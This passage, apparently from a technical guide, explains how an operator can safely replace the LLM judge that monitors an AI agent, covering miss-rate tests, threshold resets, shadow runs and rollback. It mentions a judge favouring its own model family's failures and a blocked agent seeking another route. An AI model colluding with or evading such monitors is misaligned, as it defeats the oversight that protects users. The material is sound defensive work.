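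An operator that rents its judge should change this rule in two ways. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, so a fall in false alarms can hide a rise in misses. The operator should therefore set a separate limit on the miss rate for each serious category of harm. A limit on the drop from the previous version would also allow a loss of 5 points at every update, so the operator should compare each new judge with a fixed reference as well, such as the first version it approved.

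The limits should also cover unreadable verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared two versions only on items where both gave a readable verdict. That is fair for measuring accuracy, but it would hide misses in a monitor that passes items with unreadable verdicts.

#### Score the same labelled items with both judges

The old and new judges both score the whole test set, with the same material and the prompt the monitor will use. The operator should run the old judge twice, because some verdicts will change even without an upgrade. If the old judge changes 15 verdicts on its second run, 20 differences between the old and new versions are little cause for concern.

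The operator can now apply Zhang and Yang's checks for bunching and reordering. If the scores have bunched, a reworded prompt may be worth trying, but it will need the full set of tests.

#### Reset the threshold

The operator should again use separate items to choose the threshold and to measure error rates. A common approach is to choose the threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate the same, so that reviewers' workload doesn't change. This requires only harmless items, which are plentiful.

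Shire and Kim did such a reset using 1,000 stored harmless prompts. It brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests that replaced a base model, but it didn't always restore the catch rate. In the test with the 15% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

The items labeled harmless must really be harmless. With 1,000 items and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. Ten harmful items mislabeled as harmless could get the ten highest scores and push the threshold above the scores of most harmful items that the judge should catch.

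Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless items are enough. To estimate a false-alarm rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, the operator needs about

*n* = 4 / (*r*² × *p*).

Estimating a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 4 / (0.0625 × 0.01) = 6,400 items, which cost $64 at one cent per verdict. A rate of 0.1% takes 64,000 items.

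Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, also proposes converting each release's raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. Dashboards and blocking rules can then keep their thresholds when the model changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 1.02%. The method suits classifiers with finely graded scores better than prompted judges, which may give most items a 2 or a 3 out of 5. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to move, so the operator would have to adjust the rubric instead.

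Small differences in calibration results don't justify a new threshold. Lee and colleagues had set Jev's confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of its confident verdicts were right. Applying the same rule to the new version would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration items. They kept 0.93, since it still met the 95% requirement.

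#### Compare the misses, item by item

Suppose the test set has 400 harmful items. The old judge catches 360 and the new one, with its threshold reset, catches 352. The net loss is 8 items, but the two judges disagree on many more.

| | New judge catches | New judge misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge catches | 330 | 30 | 360 |
| Old judge misses | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 352 | 48 | 400 |

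The new judge misses 30 items that the old one caught and catches 22 that the old one missed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a newly wrong answer a negative flip and measures negative flips as a share of the answers the old version got right. Here that share is 30 / 360, or 8.3%.

McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 348 items on which the judges agree, because they can't show which judge is better. If the judges were equally good, the other 52 should split about evenly:

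χ² = (30 − 22)² / (30 + 22) = 64 / 52 = 1.23.

The p-value is 0.27, or 0.33 with the exact version of the test that Yang and colleagues used. Two equally good judges would often differ by this much, so the test provides no convincing evidence that the new judge is worse.

It doesn't show that the judges are equally good either. The new judge's miss rate is 2 percentage points higher, and the 95% interval for that difference is

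2.0 ± 1.96 × √[52 − (8² / 400)] / 400 × 100 = 2.0 ± 3.5 points.

The true change in the miss rate could therefore be anywhere from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 5.5. With 50 harmful actions a day, a rise of 5.5 points would mean about 1,000 more misses a year. The same difference on a smaller test set would have been even less significant, so if an operator accepts any new judge that shows no significant difference, testing less makes approval easier.

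To show that the new judge is good enough, the operator has to choose the largest acceptable rise in the miss rate and check that the data rule out a bigger one. If that limit is 3 points, this judge fails, because even the 90% interval customary for such a test reaches 5.0. If the two judges were equally good and disagreed on 13% of items, as they did here, a larger test set of about 900 harmful items would give an 80% chance of passing. The operator has to choose the limit beforehand. Zhang and Yang derived theirs from the data, so they describe their null results as ruling out large effects, not as proof of equivalence.

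The total can also hide a serious loss in one category. The same 52 changed verdicts might be spread like this:

| Category | Items | Newly missed | Newly caught | Miss rate, old to new | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked passwords | 150 | 21 | 3 | 10% to 22% | 0.0003 |
| Deleted data | 150 | 5 | 11 | 10% to 6% | 0.21 |
| Other | 100 | 4 | 8 | 10% to 6% | 0.39 |

The new judge misses more than twice as many leaked passwords as the old one. With three tests, a cautious operator would want a p-value below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, and the result for passwords is far below that. Someone should then read the 21 newly missed items. They may share a problem that changing the prompt could fix, such as a file format the new judge misreads.

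#### Repeat the checks on the pair

The operator should then repeat the favouritism and shared-error tests with the new judge. A judge that does well overall may still be the wrong choice if the failures it newly misses are mostly the monitored agent's own. This risk is greatest when the upgrade moves the judge into the agent's model family.

#### Run both on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the new judge scores live traffic alongside the old one, but only the old judge's verdicts take effect. This can reveal problems that a test set doesn't cover. In an experiment with embodied agents such as robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected in upgrades and shadow running caught the other 40%.

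Shadow running also lets reviewers compare the two judges with little labelling. They need to label only the actions on which the verdicts differ, because only those affect the difference in how much harm the judges catch. This doesn't reveal harm that both judges miss. At the earlier price of $1,000 a day for the judge, a week of shadow running would cost another $7,000, or $700 for a random tenth of the traffic.

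Shadow mode can't fully test a monitor that blocks actions. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the task, but in shadow mode only the old judge's blocks take effect. The operator therefore won't see how the agent reacts to the new judge's blocks until the switch.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes this process for a monitor that looks for system errors disguised as plausible text. Wu, an independent researcher, wrote down the conditions for going live before reading the shadow data. The first live run in shadow mode exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu fixed before it could affect anything. The next 26 days were clean, and the monitor went live. It raised no alarms in the next 12 days of observation. Wu had committed in advance to reporting the share of correct alarms as undefined if there were none, and did so rather than treating the absence of alarms as success.

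Wu's monitor was also switched to live mode once during development and silently did nothing. After any switch, the operator should send a known harmful item through the whole monitor and check that the alarm arrives.

#### Switch gradually and keep a way back

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes two standard ways to make the switch. In a canary deployment, the new model handles a small share of the traffic, and the share grows as long as results stay good. In a blue-green deployment, the operator keeps two complete systems and can immediately move all traffic back to the old one.

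A canary limits the damage, but catching harm in its share of the traffic still depends on the new judge. For a safety monitor, it may be better to let either judge raise an alarm during the transition. In the worked case, the two judges together miss 18 of the 400 harmful items, compared with 40 for the old judge alone and 48 for the new one. If their false-alarm rates are equal, reviewers would get at most twice as many false alarms as they would from one judge.

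To switch back to the old judge, the operator needs its model name, prompt and threshold, and the program that reads its verdicts. It should restore all four together, since an old threshold with a new judge is an untested combination. The operator should also decide in advance what would trigger a return, for example two confirmed misses of a kind that the old judge caught. It can't switch back once the provider retires the old snapshot, so it should start the new judge's trial early enough to finish before then, and have another tested judge ready.

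#### Mark the break in the records

The operator should start a new series on the dashboard on the day of the switch, labelled with the new judge's version, prompt and threshold. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift* recommends never pooling results from different judge versions, even when only the prompt has changed. An average across versions could show a fall in harm that comes entirely from a more lenient judge. The operator also has to establish new error rates, anchor baselines and fingerprints.

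If managers or auditors want one continuous chart, the operator can have the new judge score a random sample of actions from before the switch and plot the results as a separate line beside the original one. The weeks of shadow running need no rescoring, because both judges were already scoring actions then.
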